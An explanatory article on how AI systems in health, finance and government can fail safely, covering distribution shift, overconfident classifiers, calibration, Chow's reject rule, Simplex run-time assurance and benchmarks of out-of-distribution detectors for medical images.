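# Handling edge cases and failures safely in AI systems used in healthcare, finance and government

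## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

A system fails safely when its failures leave people in the least harmful state available. Engineers have long built machines this way. A fuse cuts the current before the wiring burns, and a dead man's switch stops a train when the driver lets go of the handle. This is harder to do with AI systems that read scans, trade securities or check benefit claims, partly because many of their failures look the same as correct results.

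In one such failure, a patient in London who did not have diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the letter to a summary in the patient's medical record that an AI tool called Annie had written. The summary listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and it included a made-up hospital address. The patient assumed the letter was a clerical error. The next day, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through his records with him, according to the account carried by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. The blood test was already scheduled, and without it the error might have stayed in his record for years.

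### Edge cases, unfamiliar inputs and shifts

The invented diabetes was a *silent failure*, a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. Systems that write text are prone to these because a false sentence is as fluent as a true one. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several more, from tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes. One note falsely recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

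Failures often begin with an input that the designers did not plan for. An *edge case* is an input that is rare or unusual for the system but can occur in normal use. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is one unlike the model's training data. The two overlap, but a rare disease with plenty of training examples is an edge case and not an OOD input. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. It concerns the whole stream of cases, and each input may look ordinary on its own.

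| | Health | Finance | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A photograph of a rash fails to upload | A share opens at half its price after a two-for-one split | Four-weekly wages land twice in one calendar month |
| OOD input | A knee X-ray goes to a chest X-ray classifier | A feed switches from pounds to pence | A form arrives in a language absent from the training data |
| Shift: changed inputs | The hospital buys a new scanner | A phone app brings a lender younger applicants | Claims move from paper to a website |
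| Shift: changed frequency of outcomes | Flu season starts | A recession raises the default rate | An organised ring sends in false claims |
| Shift: changed relation | A new drug makes a grave finding survivable | A payment holiday makes missed payments harmless | A new law changes who qualifies |

If X is the input and Y is the outcome, a change of inputs alters P(X) but not P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the input. A change in the frequency of outcomes alters P(Y), while sick people and healthy people each look the same as before. This second change can make a good test's flags much less reliable. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Half of its flags are right where one patient in ten is sick, but only about one in twelve is right where one patient in a hundred is sick.

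A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), is the hardest shift to spot because the inputs can look the same as before. Operators find out when the true outcomes arrive, which can take years for a loan. US states are now facing this kind of change in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *'I just wanted to give up'* that changes to comply with a new federal law are inundating the computer systems that decide eligibility. Those systems don't use machine learning, but a model trained on last year's decisions would have the same trouble and would keep applying last year's law until someone retrained it.

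### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It scores each class, then converts the scores into positive percentages that add up to 100%. People read the largest percentage as the system's confidence. But the list usually has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier with the classes "pneumonia" and "normal" has to split 100% between them even when the picture shows a knee.

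A model can become more confident as its inputs move further from its training data. Suppose a toy model, trained on lumps of 5 to 30 mm, scores a lump as s = 0.2 × (size in millimetres − 15) and converts the score into a probability of cancer with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A 30 mm lump scores 3, which gives 95%. If a clerk types 300 instead of 30, the score rises to 57 and the probability rounds to 100%, which is more certain than the output for any lump in the training data.

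Many neural networks also become more confident as an input moves far enough from the training data. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, computes a function made of linear pieces. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that scaling an input up eventually lands it on one last piece, where a single linear function (plus a constant) describes the network. From there, the gap between the scores normally keeps growing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such classifiers almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Images cannot be scaled up indefinitely because pixels have a maximum brightness, and for images they proposed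 a training method that lowers confidence on inputs far from the data. It worked well and maintained the error rate on the original task.

An input's distance from the boundary between two classes is also of limited help. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out that this distance tracks confidence only where training examples are dense. Where there are no training examples, the boundary results from the designer's choice of model. They recommend always sending inputs with rare combinations of features to a person.

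Newer models that take both text and images can also fail by describing images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time, with no hint of doubt. When the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, 200 times per question, its answers leaned towards disease, and melanoma and severe heart attacks were among the common diagnoses. Those models have since had successors, but confident errors on unusual inputs persist. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), three frontier models misread clinical photographs in ways that matched the diagnosis suggested by an accompanying X-ray.

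A missing image is easy to catch, because a line of ordinary code can check that the file arrived before the model runs. To detect images that arrive but don't belong, developers use scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is.

### Calibration and how to measure it

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that outputs given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

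$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 70% confidence. It gets 744 of the first group right, which is 93%, a gap of 2 points. It gets 110 of the second group right, which is 55%, a gap of 15 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 points. This average obscures the 15-point gap in the doubtful cases, where accurate confidence matters most to a safety mechanism.

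*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports a similar result for models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. One model, MedFuse, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 2%, but the figure was about 49% among patients who had the condition in question. The second figure overstates the problem because grouping patients by their true outcome makes even a perfect forecast look bad. If a patient with a 30% risk turns out to be ill, a correct forecast of 30% counts as a 70-point gap.

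Their abstention test is better evidence. AUROC, the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, fell from 0.739 on all cases to 0.705 when the most uncertain cases were set aside, averaged over different cut-offs. Removing those cases should have raised it. Some of the drop comes from extreme cut-offs that leave a very lopsided mix of patients, but performance often stalled or fell at moderate ones too. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the averaged AUROC to 0.764, unevenly across conditions, while the average ECE worsened from 2.1% to 4.9%. A low average ECE is therefore weak evidence that a system will abstain on the right cases. It also applies only to data similar to the data it was measured on, and a distribution shift can suddenly invalidate it.

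### Noticing, choosing a default, recovering

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) separates robustness, how likely a system is to fail, from resiliency, whether it can fail safely. To fail safely, a service needs a person or an automated check to notice the problem. It also needs a *default action*, which is what happens to the person or transaction while a doubt is unresolved. Recovery includes correcting the records, finding the other people affected and deciding when the system may run again.

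A system that detects a problem with a single case can withhold a doubtful answer, which is called *abstention*. In *deferral*, it also passes the case to a named person or another system. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers itself. The *fallback* is the person, rule or simpler system that takes over when the main system abstains or staff switch it off. *Graceful degradation* means that a service relying on its fallback loses some functions or quality but keeps its essential work going.

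Handovers from an AI system to a person fail for ordinary reasons. According to Microsoft's design guidance on fallbacks, the signal to take over may arrive too late or go unnoticed, and people may not know how to take over or what to do once they have. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes the fallback even less reliable.

Switching off is mostly a sound default for a trading program. A program that sends no orders forgoes some profit, and the firm still holds whatever it has already bought, but the program stops adding to the damage. Speed also matters. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that human review suits decisions with time to spare, while decisions made in milliseconds need something like a dead man's switch. Trading firms have kill switches for this.

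Cutting off a benefit when a system fails harms people who are entitled to it. Pradhan and colleagues describe Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, whom the state denied Medicaid in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, even though she was eligible. Reversing the denial took months of pushback. Holding a decision until someone approves it can also burden people. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who gets a regular injection for back pain. Medicare, the US health insurance scheme mainly for older people, is running a pilot that uses AI in preapproving some services. Under the pilot, Curry spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned that he now needed approval only after making the first trip.

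A *fail-safe* system is designed so that a failure leads to the least harmful available state. That state depends on the job, and sometimes it is the slow and expensive one. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* cites two sources who told NBC News that a résumé-scanning tool at the US immigration enforcement agency grouped recruits who had no police background with former officers. The former officers' track required only four weeks of online training, and many of the misclassified recruits went to field offices without proper training. If the agency had sent recruits with doubtful résumés to the full course by default, a few experienced officers would have wasted some weeks.

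### Chow's rule: when to hand a case over

How doubtful does a case have to be before a system should pass it on? C. K. Chow worked out the classic answer in 1970. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer to a case is right, C_e the cost of an error and C_r the cost of a review, with a right answer costing nothing. If the system answers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_e. If a reviewer who is always right takes the case, the cost is C_r. The system should answer only when

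$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 1-p < \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

The total cost is the sum over cases, so choosing the lower-cost option for each case minimizes the total. Many papers set C_e to 1 and write c for the cost of review. The system then abstains whenever its top probability is 1 − c or less, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). In the two-class example with c = 0.2 in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and sends everything in between for review. A probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, so the estimate has to be accurate only near the thresholds.

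Suppose an error costs 50 and a review costs 2. If reviewers were perfect, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 2/50, or 4%. But real reviewers make mistakes. If they err 10% of the time, sending a case to review costs an average of 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7, and the threshold rises to 7/50, or 14%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, plus the reviewers' error rate.

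For example, a service might handle 1,000 cases, of which 700 each have a 1% chance of machine error, 200 have an 8% chance and 100 have a 30% chance.

| Policy | Coverage | Cost, perfect reviewers | Cost, reviewers who err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers everything | 100% | 2,650 | 2,650 |
| People review everything | 0% | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| System answers below 4% | 70% | 950 | 2,450 |
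| System answers below 14% | 90% | 1,350 | 1,850 |

The right threshold depends on the quality of the fallback. If a team with mediocre reviewers copies a 4% threshold from a hospital with excellent ones, it incurs a total loss of 2,450 instead of the 1,850 it could have achieved. Automation bias is even worse. If reviewers simply repeat the machine's answer, they make the same errors it does, so every review adds 2 to the loss without preventing any errors. In practice, reviewers also do better on some cases than on others, and methods that learn whom to defer to make use of this variation.

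The cost of a review also depends on the default action. If a payment continues during the review, the review costs 2. If the agency suspends the payment and the wait costs the claimant 20, the total is 22, and the threshold rises to 44% even with perfect reviewers. Applied literally, the rule would then leave the machine to decide cases it gets wrong four times in ten. The sensible response is to keep paying during the review.

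Chow's rule also extends to cases where some errors are worse than others. If the penalty is 200 for missing a disease, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review that is always correct, the system may classify a patient as healthy only when the probability of disease is below 1%, and as ill only when it is above 80%.

All this assumes the probabilities are right. If a system states 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time, the 4% rule will have it keep cases at an average cost of 5 each, when sending them for review would have cost 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

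An unfamiliar input may have no meaningful probability to compare with the threshold in Chow's rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases the model cannot tell apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. Chow's rule covers ambiguity, and a separate filter can check for novelty before an input reaches the model, so that the knee X-ray never gets a pneumonia score.

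### The Simplex pattern and its limits

Control engineers have another approach, for components that nobody can fully verify. In the *Simplex* pattern, a form of *run-time assurance*, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks it, and a switch transfers control to a simple, verified backup before the system becomes unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses this pattern, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pattern to machine-learned perception in autonomous systems.

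*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an automatic system rescuing an aircraft from an unreliable controller, in this case its human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. It is in a safe state only if its stopping distance, speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration), is less than the distance to the wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 25 metres. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed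 action would lead to. If that state is safe, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. In a *latched* design, the backup then keeps control until a release condition is met, such as a person having investigated the problem.

The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot in a study of the system thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and the system can't protect them while it is off. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using an assurance system where a simple controller could do the whole job, which would apply to a fair number of AI projects.

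The pattern needs a state that sensors can measure, a model of what happens next, an agreed line between safe and unsafe states, and a backup known to work from every safe state. Trading provides much of this. A monitor can read positions, order rates and losses immediately, and a *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit, needs little more than these numbers.

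Automated decisions on benefit claims lack most of the conditions that make it easy to fail safely. No sensor can detect whether a claimant is entitled, because that is the question the system is trying to answer. Neither paying nor stopping payment is a safe default, since a wrong payment costs public money and can leave the claimant in debt, while wrongly stopping payment can leave them unable to pay the rent. The backup is a caseworker who already has a queue of other cases.

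The idea of a recoverable state does carry over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A claimant whose payments continue during a review is in something like a recoverable state, since the agency can still correct the award either way. Once the claimant has lost a home over missed rent, the state is no longer recoverable, because back pay won't return the home. No agency can compute exactly when each household will reach that point, but it can set review deadlines well before the next rent day.

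## Detecting medical images a model was not trained for

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* estimates how unfamiliar a scan is to the model about to interpret it. Unfamiliarity can't be measured directly, so the detector calculates a score for each image from the model's own internal numbers. Images that score beyond a chosen threshold go to a person.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. All 24 are *post-hoc*, meaning they work on a finished model without retraining it. A hospital that bought its model can therefore use them, provided the vendor gives access to the model's internal values.

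The researchers trained three image classifiers and tested each on images increasingly unlike its training data. Under *covariate shift*, the classes still apply but the images look different, for example because they come from another scanner. *Near-OOD* (out-of-distribution) images resemble the training data but contain something the model never learned. *Far-OOD* images come from another area of medicine.

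| | Tissue slides (MIDOG) | Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Dividing cell, lookalike or neither | Which of six instruments, or none | Normal or Alzheimer's disease |
| Covariate shift | Other scanners | Smoke from heated tissue | Another scanner, another type of MRI image |
| Near-OOD | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Other instruments, including robotic ones in pigs | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
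| Far-OOD | Cervical cells, needle samples of breast tissue | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | Hearts and abdomens |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. The CT scans show the same people as the MRI scans, so the labels "normal" and "Alzheimer's" still apply, but Gutbrod and colleagues classify the CT scans as near-OOD because nobody should expect a model trained on MRI to work on CT scans.

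### How detectors score an image

The second-to-last layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called *features*. The last layer combines the features into one score per class, called a *logit*. Some detectors use the logits, some use the features and some use both.

A toy chest X-ray classifier with two features, a and b, shows how the scores differ. Its last layer scores pneumonia as a and normal as −a, and ignores b. In the training images, a clusters around 2 for pneumonia and −2 for normal, with a variance of 1, while b stays close to 0, with a variance of 0.25. The classifier then receives two new images, an ordinary pneumonia X-ray with (a, b) = (2, 0.2) and an image of a knee with (a, b) = (3, 4).

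The oldest and simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest percentage the classifier assigns. With s_c for the logit of class c, it is

$$\max_c \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The pneumonia X-ray has logits of 2 and −2, which give a top softmax probability of 98.2%. The knee image has logits of 3 and −3, which give 99.8%, so the detector rates it as more familiar than the pneumonia X-ray.

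The *energy score* keeps the overall size of the logits, which the conversion to percentages throws away:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

Low energy counts as familiar. The X-ray's energy is −2.02 and the knee's is −3.00, so this detector makes the same mistake.

*Mahalanobis distance* works on the features. It measures how far an image lies from the centre of the nearest class, and counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the training images vary little. If φ is the image's feature list, μ_c the average for class c and Σ the covariance (how the features vary, separately and together), the squared distance is

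$$D^2 = \min_c\, (\varphi-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi-\mu_c).$$

For the pneumonia X-ray, this is 0²/1 + 0.2²/0.25 = 0.16. For the knee, it is 1²/1 + 4²/0.25 = 65, so any sensible threshold would exclude it.

A *nearest-neighbour* detector does not require each class to form an oval cloud. It measures the distance to the k-th closest training image, usually after scaling all feature lists to the same length. For example, with k = 1 and no scaling, if the closest training images lie at (2.1, 0.2) for the X-ray and (3, 1) for the knee, the distances are 0.1 and 3.

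*ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, uses both features and logits. It first finds the directions in which training images hardly vary and takes the length of an image's features along them, the *residual*. In the toy model that is the size of b. ViM then multiplies the residual by a constant, chosen so that on training images it is on average as large as the top logit. If those averages are 0.4 and 2, the constant is 5. The result, v, serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class, in effect the "none of these" that classifiers lack, and that class gets a share of the total:

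$$\frac{e^{v}}{e^{v}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The X-ray has v = 1 and gives the imaginary class 27%. The knee has v = 20 and gives it practically 100%.

A *normalizing flow* estimates how densely training images are packed around a given point. It learns a reversible function g that turns the training data into standard bell-curve noise, where the density is easy to calculate, and then corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space:

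$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(g(x);0,I\bigr) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

For b alone, doubling it is enough to produce a standard bell curve, so g(b) = 2b. The log density is −0.3 for the X-ray and −32.2 for the knee. Real flows chain many reversible layers, and developers can apply these flows to the features or to the image itself.

The example favors the last four scores because feature b happens to respond to the knee, even though the classifier never uses b. Training does little to make a network compute features that its classifier doesn't use.

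### What a false-alarm rate means in a clinic

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random OOD image a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means the detector tends to give familiar images the higher scores. AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't show the workload at any one of them. To measure that, researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and report the share of familiar images it also stops, called the *false-alarm rate at 95% detection*.

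Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans, 20 of them out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector that catches 95% of OOD scans with a false-alarm rate of 30%. The detector stops 19 of the 20 OOD scans, but also 294 of the 980 familiar ones. Staff then have 313 scans to review, about one in sixteen of which is OOD. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2% for half of the stopped scans to be OOD.

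Benchmarks have the opposite mix. In the gallbladder test, the average shifted or OOD set is 59 times as large as the set of familiar test images, according to *OpenMIBOOD*. AUROC and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix, but the share of alarms that are correct does, so a clinic has to calculate that share from its own data.

A clinic also can't set a threshold for 95% detection without a collection of OOD images to test it on. It does have plenty of familiar images, so it can set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate (49 scans in this example), but then it doesn't know how many OOD images the detector will catch.

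### The rankings change on medical images

The table shows the benchmark's near-OOD results for seven detectors, averaged over the three medical tests. The last column gives their near-OOD results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. SCALE, the best of the 24 detectors on ImageNet, enlarges the features before calculating the energy score.

| Detector | AUROC, medical | False alarms at 95% detection, medical | AUROC, everyday photographs |
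|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 96.1% | 12.0% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 80.7% | 48.8% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 78.6% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.6% | 62.6% | 71.1% |
| SCALE | 59.7% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.2% | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 48.8% | 92.3% | 76.4% |

A team that chose its detector from the photograph results would have picked one that is not much better than chance on medical images. At these false-alarm rates, in the clinic with 980 familiar scans, the many-layer Mahalanobis detector would wrongly stop about 117 scans, ViM about 478 and the maximum softmax probability about 899. With the last of these, so few scans would get through that the model would be of little use.

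The surgical images show how confidence can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", a type of forceps, but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments it had never seen. It seems to have used "grasper" for any tool that fitted no other label. The energy score's AUROC on the robotic images was 14%, which means it usually ranked them as more familiar than the familiar ones.

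Gutbrod and colleagues suggest a reason for the reversal between medical images and photographs, but leave the question open. Medical images vary less, and medical classifiers usually have few classes, so the features of familiar images may form tighter clusters that make distance more informative.

The winning detector calculates a Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network and combines the distances in a weighted average. It has two weaknesses that its 96.1% conceals. It learns the weights from examples of OOD images, which most of its competitors never use in this way. (All the detectors with adjustable settings did have them tuned on a separate set of near-OOD images.)

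The other weakness, which matters more for patients, is that much of the detector's success seems to come from recognising equipment. On the tissue slides, five of the seven near-OOD sets differ from the training data in scanner or staining as well as cancer type, and the detector's AUROC on those was 99% or more. The other two sets came from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the training data, and only the tissue was new. On those, its AUROC fell to 72% and 74%, with false-alarm rates of 84% and 87%. The detector is therefore likely to miss a tumour type that is new to the model but photographed on the hospital's usual scanner.

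Its perfect scores on the brain scans are also uncertain, because the test included only 181 familiar scans. It caught 95% of every OOD set with no false alarms, but zero out of 181 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.6%, or 16 of the clinic's 980 scans.

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. The detectors worked on some kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) image but failed to recognise those close to the training data, known as near-OOD images. The problem persists in *MARVEL* (2026), which covers retinal, skin and bowel-tissue images. Every method it compared scored below an AUROC of 85% on classes held out of training, while results for other near-OOD images and for corrupted images were mostly above that.

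### Using more layers, or a few examples

Early layers of a network respond to edges, colours and textures, while later layers respond increasingly to features useful for the task. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) showed that no single choice of layers suits every problem. When a detector learned its layer weights from out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, it gave more weight to early layers for tissue slides, middle layers for surgical images and late layers for everyday photographs.

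Their own detector, PRISM, avoids the choice. It averages the features at each of several layers, scales them to equal length and joins them into one list. It finds the 512 directions in which familiar images vary most, then scores an image by multiplying the squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part outside them. PRISM needs no out-of-distribution examples and adds less than 1% to the running time when images arrive in batches of 16 or more.

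On the OpenMIBOOD medical tests, PRISM had an average AUROC of 94.9% across the near- and far-OOD sets. The single-layer Mahalanobis detector reached 83.5% and the many-layer version 98.4%. On ImageNet photographs, however, the many-layer version reached only 54.4%, compared with PRISM's 90.0%. Which of PRISM's two components works better also depends on the type of image. When each was used alone on medical images, the part outside the main directions scored 95.7% and the distance within them scored 91.4%. On photographs, the first scored 76.4% and the second 89.9%.

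A detector can also learn from examples of the mistakes a hospital expects. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes one such detector, RF-Deep, for a program that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. A hospital's image archive may send the program a scan of another part of the body, or the patient may have a blood clot in the lung, which can look like a tumour. The outlining program marked at least one "tumour" on almost 90% of the scans it was not trained for.

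RF-Deep uses these false tumours. It cuts four overlapping boxes from the scan around the outlined region and collects the program's features for each box from five stages of the network. A *random forest*, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote, then estimates how likely each box is to come from a lung cancer scan, and RF-Deep averages the four estimates. The forest was trained on both lung cancer scans and OOD scans. Concentrating on the suspected tumour helps RF-Deep tell apart diseases that occur in the same part of the body. If the program outlines nothing, RF-Deep has no region to examine. The researchers suggest treating a missing outline as a warning, since all the patients the program is meant for have confirmed tumours.

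The RF-Deep evaluation used 140 lung cancer scans and 1,916 others. Its 95% figure is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) scans the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar scans. OpenMIBOOD defines its 95% figure in the opposite direction.

| OOD scans | AUROC | Let through | Let through, type absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lung | 95.8% | 15.2% | 25.7% |
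| Chest scans negative for Covid-19 | 93.3% | 25.5% | 43.2% |
| Kidney cancer | 100% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Healthy pancreas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Training on example OOD scans accounted for a large part of RF-Deep's success. A Mahalanobis detector that used the same network's features but was not trained on OOD scans let through 45% of the blood-clot scans and 59% of the Covid-negative ones. Twenty lung cancer scans and twenty OOD scans, which a hospital could collect, were enough to bring the average share let through below 30%. The last column is a better guide to how RF-Deep handles unexpected types of scan. When the researchers left one type of OOD scan out of training, RF-Deep still caught misrouted abdominal scans but let through over two-fifths of the Covid-negative chest scans.

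Researchers are also testing vision-language models, which connect images with text and can classify images from written class names without training on labelled examples. *CLASP* (2026) uses these models for OOD detection on tissue slides, chest X-rays and brain MRI. Its X-ray test separates three kinds of unfamiliar image: adults with findings other than pneumonia, children, and everyday photographs. This is sensible because a detector could spot every photograph and still miss the adults with another disease.

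Detection is no easier for patient records than for images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) cites earlier work in which many detectors failed to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs in medical tables. The paper recommends checking which variables triggered an alarm and whether they matter clinically. An alarm caused by a new billing code, for example, would waste a doctor's time.

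### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors measure the wrong thing, which is a more basic problem than weak scores. A confidence-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier is between its classes, and a feature-based detector measures how far an image's features are from those seen in training. Neither measures whether the image came from a different source, and training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn that distinction.

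A small network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. The network had learned features that separate cats from trucks, and these don't separate dogs from cats, so the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, where 50% is chance, so no threshold would let it detect the dogs reliably.

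Classifiers also have low confidence on photographs that contain several objects, because more than one label is right, even though these photographs come from the same collection as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors could separate such photographs from real OOD images, the AUROC was only about 60%.

Several popular fixes do not solve the problem. One is to train many models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. With enough familiar data the models come to agree, but there are still just as many unfamiliar images in the world. Another is to add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

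Estimating density with a normalizing flow looks more principled, since it asks directly how common an image is in the training data. But the probability that an image is OOD depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})},$$

where p is the density of familiar images and q that of OOD images. A flow supplies only p. Suppose that familiar images follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD images one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The points −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar images, so a flow gives them the same score. But q/p is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If 2% of images are OOD, the chance that an image is OOD is about 13% at the first point and 0.005% at the second.

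Li and colleagues found this weakness in flows. They trained several on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect small pictures of animals and vehicles. The flows that modelled faces better were not consistently better at detecting the other pictures.

A hospital can list many of the unsuitable images it is likely to receive, such as scans of the wrong body part, of a child or from a new scanner, and collect examples. It doesn't need to detect every conceivable image. The examples provide information about q, the unknown term in the ratio. RF-Deep takes this approach with a few dozen scans. Li and colleagues accept that an "other" class can work when its examples represent what will turn up later, but they doubt that this is realistic for tasks such as driving. A radiology department is more predictable than a road, although RF-Deep's results on scan types absent from its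 training show what happens when the list is incomplete.

It is also unclear how much of the error is unavoidable. Li and colleagues estimate the unavoidable part by training a simple classifier, with access to OOD images, on the features of the second-to-last layer. They conclude that if this classifier can't separate OOD images from the rest, no detector that uses those features can. But earlier layers may keep information that later ones discard. PRISM scored 94.9% on the medical tests and the single-layer Mahalanobis detector scored 83.5%, which suggests that they do, even if part of the gain comes from recognising scanners and stains. *CORE* (2026) applies a related idea within a single layer by separating the part of the features that the classifier uses from the part it ignores, like a and b in the toy model.

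Some apparent failures are faults in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents. The model had been trained on memos, the class labelled OOD, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. But the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier given labels for which inputs were OOD could use the network's responses to separate them almost perfectly from the rest. Detectors without those labels fell short because they had no way to identify which part of the information in the responses mattered.

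Li and colleagues are right that no score built only from familiar images can be guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar one. A detector therefore can't prove that an image is safe to read, but it can still be used to filter out known accidents if it is tested on examples of each. The easiest accidents to catch don't require a neural network, because a scan file normally records the body part and the machine, and ordinary code can check both against a list.

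### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A model can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly. The surgical test includes images with medium smoke, where the instrument remains clearly visible, and heavy smoke, where it doesn't. The many-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 46% on medium smoke and 84% on heavy smoke. The 46% counts as a failure in the benchmark, but a classifier may well identify an instrument that is clearly visible, and stopping the image would then gain nothing. Similarly, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found that their tumour program was about as accurate on scans from other manufacturers' machines as on scans from the kind used in its training.

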